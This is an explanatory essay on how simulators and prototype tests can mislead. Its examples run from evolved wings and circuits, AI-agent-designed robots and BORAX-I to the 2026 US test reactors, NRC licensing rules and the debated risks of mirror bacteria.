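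The simulator treated each wing as a row of flat blades, joined so that the wing could bend and twist. It calculated the force on each blade from the blade's movement, using a formula that left out wake capture, the effect of a wing meeting air disturbed by its previous stroke. A full simulation of the airflow would have been too slow for scoring so many designs.

The team built three hand-designed wings and 13 of the evolved ones, chosen to cover a range of sizes and predicted lifts. Each wing weighed about a gram, cost about a dollar in materials and took two hours to assemble. A test rig flapped each wing five times a second and measured its lift. The table shows seven of the 16 wings, in order of measured lift.

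| Wing | Span (mm) | Predicted lift (g) | Measured lift (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved, C | 308 | 2.9 | 10.1 |
| Evolved, A | 308 | 3.4 | 7.3 |
| Evolved, G | 393 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| Best hand design | 250 | 3.8 | 6.4 |
| Evolved, J | 454 | 13.0 | 4.5 |
| Evolved, M | 526 | 13.9 | 4.4 |
| Evolved, H | 479 | 12.3 | 2.3 |

The rank correlation between predicted and measured lift is about −0.65 for the 13 evolved wings, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The wing with the lowest predicted lift produced the most. If the team had built only the five wings with the highest predictions, the best of them would have produced 4.5 g of lift, less than the best hand design.

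Most of this comes from the difference between short and long wings. The seven evolved wings under 400 mm averaged 5.0 g in the simulator and 6.9 g on the rig, while the six over 440 mm averaged 11.3 g in the simulator and 3.1 g on the rig. Among those six, the simulator's ranking partly matched the rig's, with a correlation of 0.66, though six wings are too few to prove much.

Rosser and colleagues define the gap as measured minus predicted lift, divided by the highest prediction. Real wings matched or beat their predictions up to a moderate size, then fell far short, and the gap was largest for wing H, at −0.72. The team had expected the gap to worsen steadily as wings got longer and needed more blades in the simulator. They suggest that small errors in the blades compound along the wing, and that wake capture helped the short wings. Length seems to matter more than the number of blades,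 because wings G and H both had three blades, but the gap for G was only −0.06.

Three evolved wings beat the best hand design, although two of them had the lowest predictions of all 13. The team discovered this only because it built wings from the whole range of predictions.

*Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, a newsletter report, describes wireless chips that researchers designed with an evolutionary algorithm and a surrogate model. Unlike the flapping wings, the chips they built performed about as predicted, perhaps because radio-wave simulators leave out less than the wing simulator did.

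### Noise, varied parameters and a few builds

Robotics researchers had been working on this problem since the 1990s. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* lists the remedies of that time: basing the simulator on measurements of the real robot, calibrating it against that robot, and adding random noise to the simulated sensors and motors. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested claims that such remedies work, using a simulator of the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot.

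Adding random noise to a simulation makes an optimizer less likely to exploit errors that affect only a narrow range of designs. Suppose a design has one setting between 0 and 1, and the simulator wrongly adds 10 to the score inside a band 0.01 wide. An optimizer that scores exact settings will probably find the band and stay there. If the simulator instead shifts the setting at random within a range 0.2 wide and averages many runs, a design in the band gets the false bonus in only a twentieth of them, so the bonus adds only 0.5 to its average score.

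Noise would hardly have helped with the flapping wings, because the simulator overrated every evolved wing longer than 440 mm, and small variations would still have left those wings too long. Noise also can't add a physical rule that the simulator lacks. In the simulator behind *Bridging Language and Physics* (2026), a study of flexible robots designed by a language model, the tendons that moved the robots could pass through body parts in their way, whereas real cables have to go around them.

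Engineers can also vary the simulator's parameters, such as friction, between runs and keep the designs that work across the range. Roboticists call this domain randomization. It guards against wrong values only in the parameters that engineers choose to vary.

In *JARVIS*, Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent design a filter to remove 60 Hz mains hum from a signal. The agent simulated 300 versions, varying the parts' values within their manufacturing tolerances. It then built one board with a robot arm and desktop machines, and measured it.

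| Quantity | Required | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency removed most strongly | 59 to 61 Hz | 60.29 Hz | 60.29 Hz |
| Share of a 60 Hz signal left | at most 1% | 0.24% | 0.30% |
| Share of a 1 Hz signal passed | 93 to 107% | 95% | 86% |
| Share of a 10 kHz signal passed | 93 to 107% | 99.8% | 98% |

The board did its main job almost exactly as predicted but failed the check at 1 Hz. According to the agent's analysis, the parts were fine, but the output was driving a heavier electrical load than the one used in the simulation. The 300 versions differed only in their parts, so they didn't reveal the problem with the load.

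A third remedy is to build a few designs during the search and learn from them which kinds perform as predicted. Rosser and colleagues describe such a method, which Sylvain Koos and others developed for robot controllers. After a design does badly in reality, the search is likely to avoid similar ones. Applied to the flapping wings, this method could have led the search to avoid long wings after two or three builds. But a version that avoided wings whose lift was far above or below the prediction would also have avoided wing C, which gave more than three times its predicted lift.

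Feeding measurements back into the design is still uncommon in some fields. *From proof of concept to practice* (2026), a review of AI methods for metasurfaces (thin patterned surfaces that control light), found that 15% of studies do it. In one example, researchers made and measured an optical coupler six times, correcting the design after each round. The resulting coupler let through about 47% of the light, compared with 13% for the baseline.

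### Robots designed by AI agents

In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of learning from builds. They asked four AI agents to design small robots from plastic construction parts, motors and, for some tasks, a 3D-printed part. Each robot had to cross an obstacle, such as a wall, a gap or a rope, at one of three levels of difficulty.

The first simulator used public data about the parts. The researchers built all fifteen robots that passed in simulation, but none crossed its real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart and gears came out of mesh. One kind of pin held less than a fifth of the twisting force assumed in the simulator.

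An AI agent then asked for bench tests of the parts and corrected the simulator until it reproduced videos of real runs. The four agents used this version to design new robots, and 57 of the 86 that passed in simulation also crossed in reality. The success rate was 77% at the easiest level, 68% at the middle one and 42% at the hardest. The researchers compared simulated and real crossing times for 48 robots and found a rank correlation of 0.78. That figure leaves out every robot that failed, so it probably overstates the simulator's accuracy.

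The agents watched videos of the 18 failures at the two easier levels and redesigned the robots. Most redesigns had to pass at least three of five simulations with varied parameters before anyone built them. The redesigns reduced the failures to five and raised the success rate at those levels from 73 to 93%. But the agents had just watched their robots fail on the same courses, so 73% is the better estimate of how often a new design would succeed.

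The agents also made robots as light or as fast as they could, typically cutting the mass by 30 to 48%. Nehme and colleagues built only one of these, a light robot, and it failed. Harder optimization gives the agents more opportunity to exploit errors in the model, so a smaller share of these robots might work than of those that only had to pass.

### A circuit evolved on a chip

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, eliminated model error by using a physical chip instead of a simulator. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, whose logic cells a computer can rewire in moments. An evolutionary algorithm set the 1,800 bits that control a 10-by-10 corner of its cells.

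The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson allowed neither a clock nor any parts outside the chip. Each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, around 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat, and many people thought the task couldn't be done.

Each generation had 50 circuits. The program loaded each circuit onto the chip, played ten half-second tones in random order, and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two frequencies. It kept the best circuit and made the other 49 by recombining and altering good ones. None of the first 50 could do the task at all. After 220 generations the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output, and by generation 3,500 its output looked right on an oscilloscope. The last stray pulses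 disappeared around generation 4,100. All 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

Thompson then froze cells at constant values to see which ones mattered, and only 32 of the 100 did. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet freezing them made the circuit work less well, and one was essential. He suggested that they acted on their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Designers of digital circuits normally follow rules that let them ignore such effects, but Thompson's algorithm had no such rules and scored only the output voltage.

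The circuit also depended on temperature. During the search, the chip stayed within 5°C of 31.2°C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. Thompson heated it to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. At each extreme, its output for one of the tones became unsteady. Its timing relied on the electrical properties of its components, which change with temperature.

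When Thompson loaded the best circuit into a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final generation was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. He worried that the circuit would fail on another chip of the same type, since no two are exactly alike, but he doesn't report trying one in the 1996 paper.

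### Circuits that used the laboratory

Even without a simulator, a search can exploit flaws in the test bench. Thompson met this problem at the start. His measuring circuit responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so a useless circuit that copied its input got a small score, and the search got stuck on such circuits. He had to recalibrate the score so that they scored zero.

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes how Layzell used an evolutionary search to look for a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates its own steady signal. The search could use ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. Half of the 20 runs succeeded, but some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, with the tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. The test sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds,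 and the radio signal was steady enough over that time to score well. The score also rewarded any strong output, even noise, because the search had failed to get started without that reward.

Other evolved circuits stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench or the oscilloscope, which had given them a path to ground. Replacing the transistors in an oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30%. Nobody intended these circuits to depend on their test conditions, unlike products that makers design to recognise a test.

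The test equipment may also explain why the hum filter failed at 1 Hz. The agent had assumed the measuring instruments would put a 909 kΩ load on the board, but the measurements fitted a load of about 340 kΩ. Zhou and colleagues name two possible causes: current leaking across the board, and an extra 500 kΩ path to ground inside one instrument. That path would lower the expected load to roughly 320 kΩ, so the instrument alone could account for the failure. A board that fails on the bench might therefore pass in the equipment it was meant for, or the reverse.

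### What a prototype test covers

A prototype test has its own validation domain, which is the units, conditions and duration tested. That domain was narrow in all these projects.

| Test | Units | Conditions | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flapping wings | one wing per design | fixed to a rig, 5 flaps per second | 5 flaps (1 second) |
| Tone circuit, during the search | one corner of one chip | about 26 to 36°C | ten half-second tones |
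| Oscillators, during the search | one circuit board | near running computers | 2 milliseconds |
| AI-designed robots | one robot per design | one indoor course | up to three tries |

Beyond these limits, people have to extrapolate from a test just as they do from a simulator. For example, a one-second flapping test can't show whether a wing will tear after an hour.

Thompson planned to widen the domain by scoring each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and run at different supply voltages. This amounts to varying the parameters in real hardware. But ten chips still say little about the thousands that a factory might sell. If a fraction q of all chips cannot run a circuit, the chance that ten randomly chosen chips all run it is

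(1 − q)^10

For q = 0.26 this is about 5%, so ten successes out of ten are weak evidence against a failure rate of one in four. The formula also assumes that the ten chips were not used to choose the circuit. If the search used them, the chosen circuit may suit those ten in particular, as the first circuit suited its corner of the chip. Testers would need to try it on fresh chips to find out.

Thompson was able to run about 250,000 trials on the real chip without screening the circuits first, because no setting of the cells could damage the chip.

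## Test reactors and the staged start of a new design

Engineers can't test a new reactor as freely as Thompson tested his circuits. They most need to know how it behaves in a sudden surge of power or a loss of cooling, and either could wreck the reactor and spread radioactive material. Before running such a test, they need good reasons to think it won't hurt anyone, and those reasons normally include a forecast from the model the test is meant to check. If the model is badly wrong, the safety plan may fail too.

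Experimenters have two main ways to deal with this circularity. They can protect people with measures that would work even if the forecast were far off, such as distance. They can also run a staged test, in which the hazard rises with each step and the results must agree with prediction before the next step begins. The builders of a small reactor in Idaho used both methods in 1953 and 1954, and their forecast for the last step was wrong.

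### A reactor destroyed on purpose

Argonne National Laboratory built the reactor, BORAX-I, at a remote testing station. Water in its core cooled the fuel and slowed the neutrons, which split uranium more readily when they are slow. Argonne's scientists expected the water to protect the reactor during a surge of power. In a surge, some of the water boils, the steam pushes other water out of the core, and the chain reaction dies down.

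Dietrich's *Experimental Investigation of the Self-Limitation of Power During Reactivity Transients* describes tests of whether a reactor could limit its own power surges. From a trailer half a mile away, operators held the reactor at about 1 watt. They then released a control rod, which absorbs neutrons, and strong springs shot it out of the core. Power climbed until steam stopped it, and between 1 and 20 seconds later a timer dropped the other rods in. During 1953 the team made the surges faster in steps, taking each step only when earlier results suggested it would be safe. The fastest surges threw water about 30 feet into the air and bent the fuel plates, but the plates did not get dangerously hot.

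By 1954 the team had a replacement reactor on the way. After consulting the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, they decided to end the tests with a power surge just violent enough to start melting the fuel. This time the water would start below boiling point, and they had only a few results from such tests on which to base a forecast.

| | Forecast | Result on 22 July 1954 |
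|---|---|---|
| Time for power to grow 2.7-fold | 2.0 to 2.5 milliseconds | 2.6 milliseconds |
| Energy released | about 80 MJ | about 135 MJ |
| Fuel plates melted | about 4% | most of them |

The surge was slightly slower than planned, which should have made it milder, but it released 1.7 times the forecast energy. The damage exceeded the forecast by much more, because a fuel plate melts only once it has absorbed enough energy. The team had expected only the hottest plates, in the middle of the core, to melt. With 1.7 times the energy everywhere, any plate forecast to get at least about 60% of the way to melting also melted. The reactor's tank burst, and pieces of fuel plate landed 200 to 300 feet away.

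Dietrich blames the uncertainties of extrapolation. He adds that the energy was not far from what the earlier, milder tests would suggest, which by July included a new series with cool water. But he drew that comparison after the result was known, and in the fastest surge of the new series, power grew only about a fifth as fast as in the last test. Somewhere between those two rates, the damage changed from slight bending to violent destruction, and experimenters later ran another series of tests, on a reactor called SPERT-I, to explore that range.

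Although the prediction was wrong, nobody was hurt, because the team had not relied on it for protection. The debris travelled about a ninth of the distance to the control trailer. The surge split less than 2 mg of uranium, so it made little new radioactive material. The team had planned to run the test a day earlier, but according to Idaho National Laboratory, a meteorologist called it off because the wind was in the wrong direction.

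Forecasts for such tests can also be accurate. When Los Alamos scientists deliberately destroyed a nuclear rocket reactor called Kiwi in the Nevada desert, the result matched their calculations almost exactly, as Time's *Nuclear Energy Destruction on Jackass Flats* reported. But experimenters can't tell beforehand whether a forecast will be accurate.

On 1 March 1954, less than five months before the test that destroyed BORAX-I, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The test, called Castle Bravo, released the energy of 15 million tons of TNT, about two and a half times the forecast. The organisers had based their safety plans on the smaller figure, and the wind also carried fallout towards inhabited islands. Radioactive ash fell on the people of Rongelap and Utirik atolls, on American servicemen at a weather station, and on a Japanese fishing boat outside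 the declared danger zone. The boat's radio operator died that September, and the Rongelap islanders had to leave their home for years. As multiples of the forecast, the errors in the two tests were not very different. Bravo did far more harm because it released vastly more energy and because the safety of people outside the test depended on the forecasts being right.

### Loading fuel in steps

Operators can start a new reactor more gently, because the hazard depends mostly on the power level and on how long the reactor has run. They control both, so they can begin with each close to zero and work upwards. Some hazards don't allow a staged start. The first mirror bacterium built, for example, may already be dangerous.

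Operators begin by finding out how much fuel makes the core critical, meaning able to sustain a chain reaction. Let k be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. While k is below 1, every chain of fissions dies out, so operators place a steady source of neutrons in the core. The chains have an average length of 1 + k + k² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − k). A detector beside the core therefore counts neutrons at a rate of about

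count rate = A / (1 − k)

where A depends on the source and the detector. The core multiplies the source tenfold at k = 0.9 and a hundredfold at k = 0.99. As k approaches 1, the inverse of the count rate shrinks to zero. After each batch of fuel, operators plot this inverse against the amount of fuel and extend the line to zero, which gives a forecast of the critical loading. A common rule is to add no more than half of the fuel that the forecast would allow, then count again.

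The table shows how this works with invented numbers, for a core that becomes critical at 26 fuel elements.

| Fuel elements | Counts per second | Inverse count (first row = 1) | Forecast critical loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1.00 | |
| 16 | 143 | 0.70 | 30 |
| 22 | 333 | 0.30 | 26.5 |
| 24 | 667 | 0.15 | 26 |

The forecast made at 16 elements is four elements too high because the plot isn't quite straight. An operator who trusted it and added 12 elements at once would have passed the critical point without warning. The rule allows only half the gap, which is seven elements, so the operator can correct the forecast from the next count while still safely short of 26.

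This procedure largely avoids the circularity, because the forecast is based on measurements of the reactor itself. The designers' simulator also predicts the critical loading, but if the counts don't match its prediction, the operators can stop adding fuel while every chain reaction still dies out. The mild surges in BORAX-I gave no comparable warning of how much fuel the last one would melt.

Just beyond the critical point, power rises slowly enough to control. In uranium fuel, about 0.7% of the neutrons emerge seconds after the fission that produced them, and these delayed neutrons limit how fast the chain reaction grows as long as k exceeds 1 by less than 0.7%. In the last BORAX-I test, k exceeded 1 by about 4%, so the other neutrons could sustain the growth alone. Each took only about 65 millionths of a second to cause the next fission or disappear. Dividing that time by 0.04 − 0.007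 gives about 2 milliseconds for power to grow 2.7-fold, the fast end of the team's forecast. At the measured rate, power takes about 60 milliseconds to climb from 1 watt to 13 billion watts, the lower estimate of the peak, so no operator could have intervened.

### What a test at near-zero power covers

A reactor can be critical at almost any power. World Nuclear News' *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program* (2026) describes zero-power criticality as a self-sustaining chain reaction that does not reach full operating temperature and needs no working fluid to remove heat. At zero power, operators measure how much fuel the core needs, how strongly each control rod slows the reaction and how the neutrons spread through the core. These measurements validate the part of the simulator that tracks neutrons. Operators also test whether the detectors and rod drives work.

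Low-power tests can't show whether the cooling system works, because there is hardly any heat to remove. They also reveal little about feedback, the way the multiplication factor k changes as the core heats up. In BORAX-I, warming the water by 100°F lowered k by about 0.7%, which helped to keep the reactor stable. In a new design the effect might be weaker than predicted, or heat might even speed up the reaction. Operators can learn something about feedback by testing a hot core at low power, but that doesn't reproduce the uneven temperatures and stresses of a core that heats itself. Low-power tests also can't show whether the fuel will crack, swell or leak after months at full power, because the fuel has barely been used.

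Another thing missing from a zero-power test is decay heat. The fragments of split uranium go on releasing heat after the chain reaction stops, so a reactor needs cooling even when it is off. A common approximation for this heat is

P / P₀ = 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

where P₀ is the power before shutdown, T is how long the reactor ran and t is the time since it stopped, both in seconds. An hour after a 10 MW reactor stops at the end of a year's running, it still produces about 107 kW. If the same reactor has run at 10 watts for one hour, the figure an hour later is less than a fiftieth of a watt. A design with a fatal flaw in its emergency cooling would pass the second test easily.

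### Hold points and running time

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors. According to the NRC's *A Regulatory Review Roadmap For Non-Light Water Reactors* (2017), operators test the equipment before they load fuel, then run tests below criticality, at first criticality, at low power and at rising power. Between steps there may be a hold point, where the operators stop until someone with authority has reviewed the results and let them continue.

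| Stage | What operators can newly check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Before fuel | pumps, valves, sensors, rod drives | the chain reaction |
| Near-zero power | critical loading, strength of control rods | cooling, most feedback |
| Rising power | heat removal, feedback in a hot core | fuel after long running |
| Long run at full power | fuel wear, decay heat | accidents that nobody staged |

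The order also limits the harm from a mistake. The NRC notes that an accident in the first weeks or months of operation would generally release less radioactive material, because long-lived fission products such as caesium-137 have not yet built up. Testers can reduce the risk further by starting a safety test from lower power or after only a day of running.

Equipment in a first-of-a-kind plant tends to fail more often when it is new, so early tests are not milder in every respect. The NRC also warns that some safety functions may work better early on than they do later, in which case a successful early test would overstate how well they would work with an older core.

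Some conditions take years to reach. Operators of today's water-cooled plants replace about a third of the fuel at a time, and the mixture of old and new fuel takes four or five refuelings to settle into a steady pattern, called an equilibrium core. The US Department of Energy once proposed a demonstration period of at least five years for a planned gas-cooled prototype.

### The reactors of 2026

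In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to approve at least three test reactors outside its national laboratories, aiming for them to go critical by 4 July 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026), the department chose 11 projects from 10 companies for its Reactor Pilot Program in August 2025. The companies pay all the costs and run their tests under the department's authority, without an NRC licence.

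The department reviews each private project in five steps: a partnership agreement, an agreement on the approach to nuclear safety, a preliminary safety analysis, a final safety analysis, and a readiness review before startup. Seven new designs had gone critical by late November 2026, including two at a government site in Nevada that were not part of the department's pilot programmes.

| Reactor | Developer | Place | First critical in 2026 |
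|---|---|---|---|
| ZiaCore | Los Alamos National Laboratory | Nevada | April to May |
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 June |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | Utah | 18 June |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | Idaho National Laboratory | 30 June |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 July |
| Groves-1 | Oklo | Texas | 5 August |
| eVinci, one-fifth scale | Westinghouse | Nevada | 24 August |

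The Department of Energy (2026) counts the July goal as exceeded, with four reactors instead of three. However, the order had asked for three reactors outside the national laboratories, and only one of the four, Ward 250, was outside them.

Mark-0's zero-power test showed that the core could sustain a chain reaction, and that operators could control it at a power where cooling hardly mattered. When the reactor went critical, the Department of Energy announced that the test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely", which a zero-power test can't do. Two weeks later the Department of Energy (2026) described the result for Ward 250 more accurately, as a controlled chain reaction that a reactor must achieve before it can generate power.

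The tests also differ in how closely the tested reactor resembles the one its developer wants to sell. Westinghouse made its small version of eVinci critical again at 663°C, which provides data on the physics of a hot core. But a smaller core loses a larger share of its neutrons through its surface, so the company needs a model to apply the results to the full-size design. Antares has dismantled Mark-0 to make room for its successor, Mark-1. According to Freedom Bunker, the company intends to generate electricity with Mark-1 at full power for half a year in 2027. Patel (2026) reports in *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1* that the department is still reviewing that design.

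Groves-1 shows how the department uses hold points. Oklo passed its readiness review in July, and the reactor reached criticality at low power in August. The department cleared the final hold point in November, and World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026) describes the reactor as cleared for unrestricted operations. Oklo (2026) plans to use it for research and training, including criticality measurements to support its design models. During one startup, operators wore eye-tracking glasses to help the company improve the control layout.

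Three more reactors were close to starting in late November. One was Idaho National Laboratory's own reactor, MARVEL, which the laboratory expected to go critical in December in a "dry" test without coolant. Another was Last Energy's pilot in Texas, which uses the full-scale core of the company's 20 MW commercial design. Last Energy had an approved safety analysis for the pilot and was waiting for the readiness review.

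The most informative test may be Kaleidos, a 1 MW reactor from the company Radiant. Its safety analysis, which the department approved in October, was the first in the industry to cover full-power operation. Radiant plans five phases, from first criticality to the equivalent of 60 days at full power. According to the decay-heat formula, an hour after shutdown, a reactor that has run for 60 days produces more than 90% as much heat as one that has run for a year. Kaleidos could therefore provide a realistic test of cooling in the first hours after shutdown. However, caesium-137 builds up almost in proportion to running time, so 60 days would produce only about 3% of the amount in a core that had run for five years. This would limit tests of how well the fuel holds its radioactive contents.

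### What a commercial licence requires

A company that wants to sell power from a new kind of reactor needs a licence from the NRC, which has a rule about test evidence, 10 CFR 50.43(e). The rule applies to designs that differ significantly from water-cooled reactors of the kind licensed before 1997, or that use simplified, passive or other new means to stay safe. Its text in the online federal code (eCFR), *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications*, gives applicants two options.

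Under one option, the applicant shows by analysis, tests, experience or some combination that each safety feature works and that the features don't interfere with each other. Even if analysis alone is used to show that a feature works, there must be enough data to assess the "analytical tools used for safety analyses" over a sufficient range of normal operation, disturbances and accidents, including an equilibrium core. In the terms used for other simulators, the validation domain must include accident conditions.

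The other option is to test a prototype plant, similar to the commercial plant in size and all its features, over the same range. The NRC may require extra protection during the tests because the safety case is still incomplete. Its 2017 guidance mentions remote sites, additional safety systems, a staged startup, limits on operation and a short licence. Applicants should estimate the uncertainty in their analysis before the tests, predict how much the results will reduce it, and add protection where the safety margin is small. This is a practical answer to the circular problem, though the applicant supplies the uncertainty estimate as well as the analysis. The NRC wrote in 2017 that the American industry had discussed using such a prototype for many years but had never done so.

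The code doesn't define a "sufficient" range, and engineers have no accepted measure of how far a prediction may go beyond the test data, so the NRC must use its judgement. A zero-power test covers only the part of the range that concerns the physics of a core at low power, and it supplies almost no data on the accidents that matter most.

Under section 53.440(a)(1) of Part 53, the NRC's newer set of licensing rules, applicants must show by a combination of analysis, test programmes, prototype testing and operating experience that each design feature can do its safety job. They must consider how features affect each other and the conditions over the plant's lifetime. The NRC describes this as the same basic requirement as section 50.43(e).

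### Using another department's approval

In October 2026 the NRC changed both sets of rules so that applicants can cite an earlier authorisation of their design by the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War). The applicant must explain how that work meets the NRC's requirements and address any changes, such as those to the design, site, hazards or safety assumptions. The rule took effect on 25 November.

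The NRC changed one important point after receiving about 140 comments. The April proposal (NRC, 2026) would have added the earlier authorisation, with successful testing, as a third option beside the two in 50.43(e). The final version puts it in a separate paragraph, 50.43(f), as a way for applicants to show that they meet 50.43(e). An applicant with only a zero-power test would therefore still need evidence about cooling, accidents and an equilibrium core. But the applicant may draw that evidence from the other department's safety analysis as well as from its tests. Much then depends on how closely the NRC examines the analysis.

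Official statements differ on how much the NRC will rely on the other departments' reviews. In an executive order of May 2025, the president told the NRC to consider only new risks and not to revisit those that the other departments had already addressed. In April the NRC said it expected not to repeat technical reviews of the same issues. After critics objected, the agency said that "nothing in this rule allows the NRC to forego an independent review", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, has set targets of roughly 18 months for reviewing a first-of-a-kind design and 12 months for a repeat. The NRC took almost 42 months to review an application from the reactor company NuScale.

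### The case for building early

Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* defends the pilot programme as a return to building, testing and improving before scaling up. American nuclear projects have often gone almost directly from paper to a full-size commercial plant, so the first customer paid for every unexpected problem. Builders adding two large reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia repeatedly had to stop work to solve problems. A small prototype exposes such problems while they are cheap to fix, such as a part that arrives slightly too large or pieces that workers can't assemble in the planned order.

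This is a good argument about construction, and the 2026 tests support it. A simulator of neutrons and heat can't show whether a supplier will deliver or whether operators will look at the right dial. The argument is weaker for safety, because most of what the companies have learned so far is not about accidents. For example, Antares' chief executive, Jordan Bramble, said that beyond reactor physics the company had mastered its regulatory pathway and supply chain.

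Running a small reactor at zero or low power helps check the simulator, since a wrong prediction of the critical loading would be a serious warning about it, and developers need to get past this stage in any case. Breakthrough Journal also reports the opposite view, that such reactors are mostly symbolic. That goes too far, but the critics are right that the result is little evidence of how the reactor will behave at full power.

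They also worry about speed. Breakthrough Journal concedes that the 4 July date was chosen partly for effect and matched no specific technical need. Aalo-X went critical 19 minutes after midnight on the day of the deadline. In a staged test, each step should wait for the results of the last one, and a fixed date makes waiting harder. Near-zero power leaves plenty of room for a mistake, but the same pressure would be more dangerous during the full-power tests.

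Independence may be the more lasting problem. The Department of Energy promotes the programme, was responsible for meeting the president's goal and decides whether each reactor is safe to start. Opponents of the October rule, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department, feared that it could bypass independent civilian oversight. Some commenters noted that military data may be classified, and that the other departments accept different levels of risk and have different rules for containing radioactive material. A fresh review also has a technical benefit, because a reviewer who starts from another agency's analysis can easily repeat its mistakes, just as two simulators can give the same result because they share an error.

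The NRC's capacity to do its own analysis is also shrinking. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people it had lost were its most senior and experienced. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs. In November the agency narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). The BORAX-I team consulted a committee of that name, among others, in 1954 before destroying its reactor.

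## Mirror bacteria, where the first one built may be the danger

A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made of mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Nobody has built one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, RAND, 2026) estimates that scientists might do so in the next 10 to 30 years. Some biologists who once hoped to build one now argue that nobody should, because they think it could kill people, animals and plants, and that nobody could remove it once it had spread. The first prototype may therefore be dangerous in itself, whereas reactor operators can approach a hazard in steps.

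### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Chemists call this handedness chirality. Life uses almost entirely one form of each molecule. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. The two forms react identically to heat, water and anything else without handedness, but differently to other handed molecules, as a right hand fits only one of the two gloves.

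A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form throughout. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, expect it to look normal in a laboratory culture and to tolerate the same temperatures and acidity as its ordinary counterpart. The differences would appear when it met other organisms, because enzymes, immune receptors and viruses recognise their targets by shape.

Organisms that can't interact with a mirror cell may also be unable to eat it or fight it off, but researchers once saw this mismatch as a safety feature. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (Rigouts and Becker, 2026) describes a hope that mirror life would provide a "buffer zone" for risky research. *Regenesis*, a book by George Church and Ed Regis, similarly suggested that it could serve as a sealed-off sandbox for experiments, as *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts, but Church later signed the warning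 against building mirror bacteria.

### The 2024 warning

That warning came from 38 scientists in nine countries. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, summarised their 299-page technical report. They wrote that most of them had begun as sceptics and that their analysis was necessarily uncertain, but they could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. Their argument has four premises: a mirror bacterium could escape immune systems and predators, it could find enough food, containment could fail, and nobody could undo a release.

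The evidence on immunity comes mostly from experiments on single molecules. Mirror proteins resisted the cutting that immune cells must do before displaying fragments of an invader, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Cooper and Sweere also point to two kinds of inherited disorder, each of which disables a large part of the immune system. Both cause severe infections from early life and kill at least 40% of patients despite aggressive treatment. A mirror bacterium would probably evade more defences than either disorder disables.

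The weak point is the step from single molecules to a whole cell. Some defences don't depend on handedness. Certain immune cells, for example, swallow even latex beads and asbestos fibres, and attack what they swallow with reactive chemicals that would also damage a mirror cell. The working defences could partly make up for the disabled ones if they act independently, but if each step depends on the one before, a single failure could stop the whole response. The microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall note in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (2026) that animals can make antibodies against a bacterial coat of right-handed amino acids. The mismatch in handedness might also make the bacterium less harmful by preventing it from invading host cells. Nobody knows how these effects balance, according to the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), the notes of a British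 expert meeting.

The argument that mirror bacteria would escape their predators is stronger for viruses than for other enemies. Phages, the viruses that are the most common cause of bacterial death, could not reproduce in a mirror cell because it could not read their genes. Single-celled grazers might still swallow mirror bacteria but would struggle to digest them. Drying, heat and competition for food would kill mirror bacteria as they do ordinary ones. In one experiment, researchers could still detect a mirror DNA tag in pond water after a year, while the ordinary version lasted a day. This shows that mirror DNA is durable, but not that a mirror cell would stay alive that long.

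The most disputed premise is that a mirror bacterium could find enough food outside a laboratory. It could not use most of the sugars and amino acids around it. John Glass, one of the scientists who issued the warning, told Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that many of them first assumed it would starve. They changed their minds because some nutrients have no handedness, and some ordinary bacteria can live on those alone. But Cooper and Sweere expect the restricted diet to slow growth, and they say nobody knows whether the many unfamiliar substances in a natural environment would be toxic to a mirror cell.

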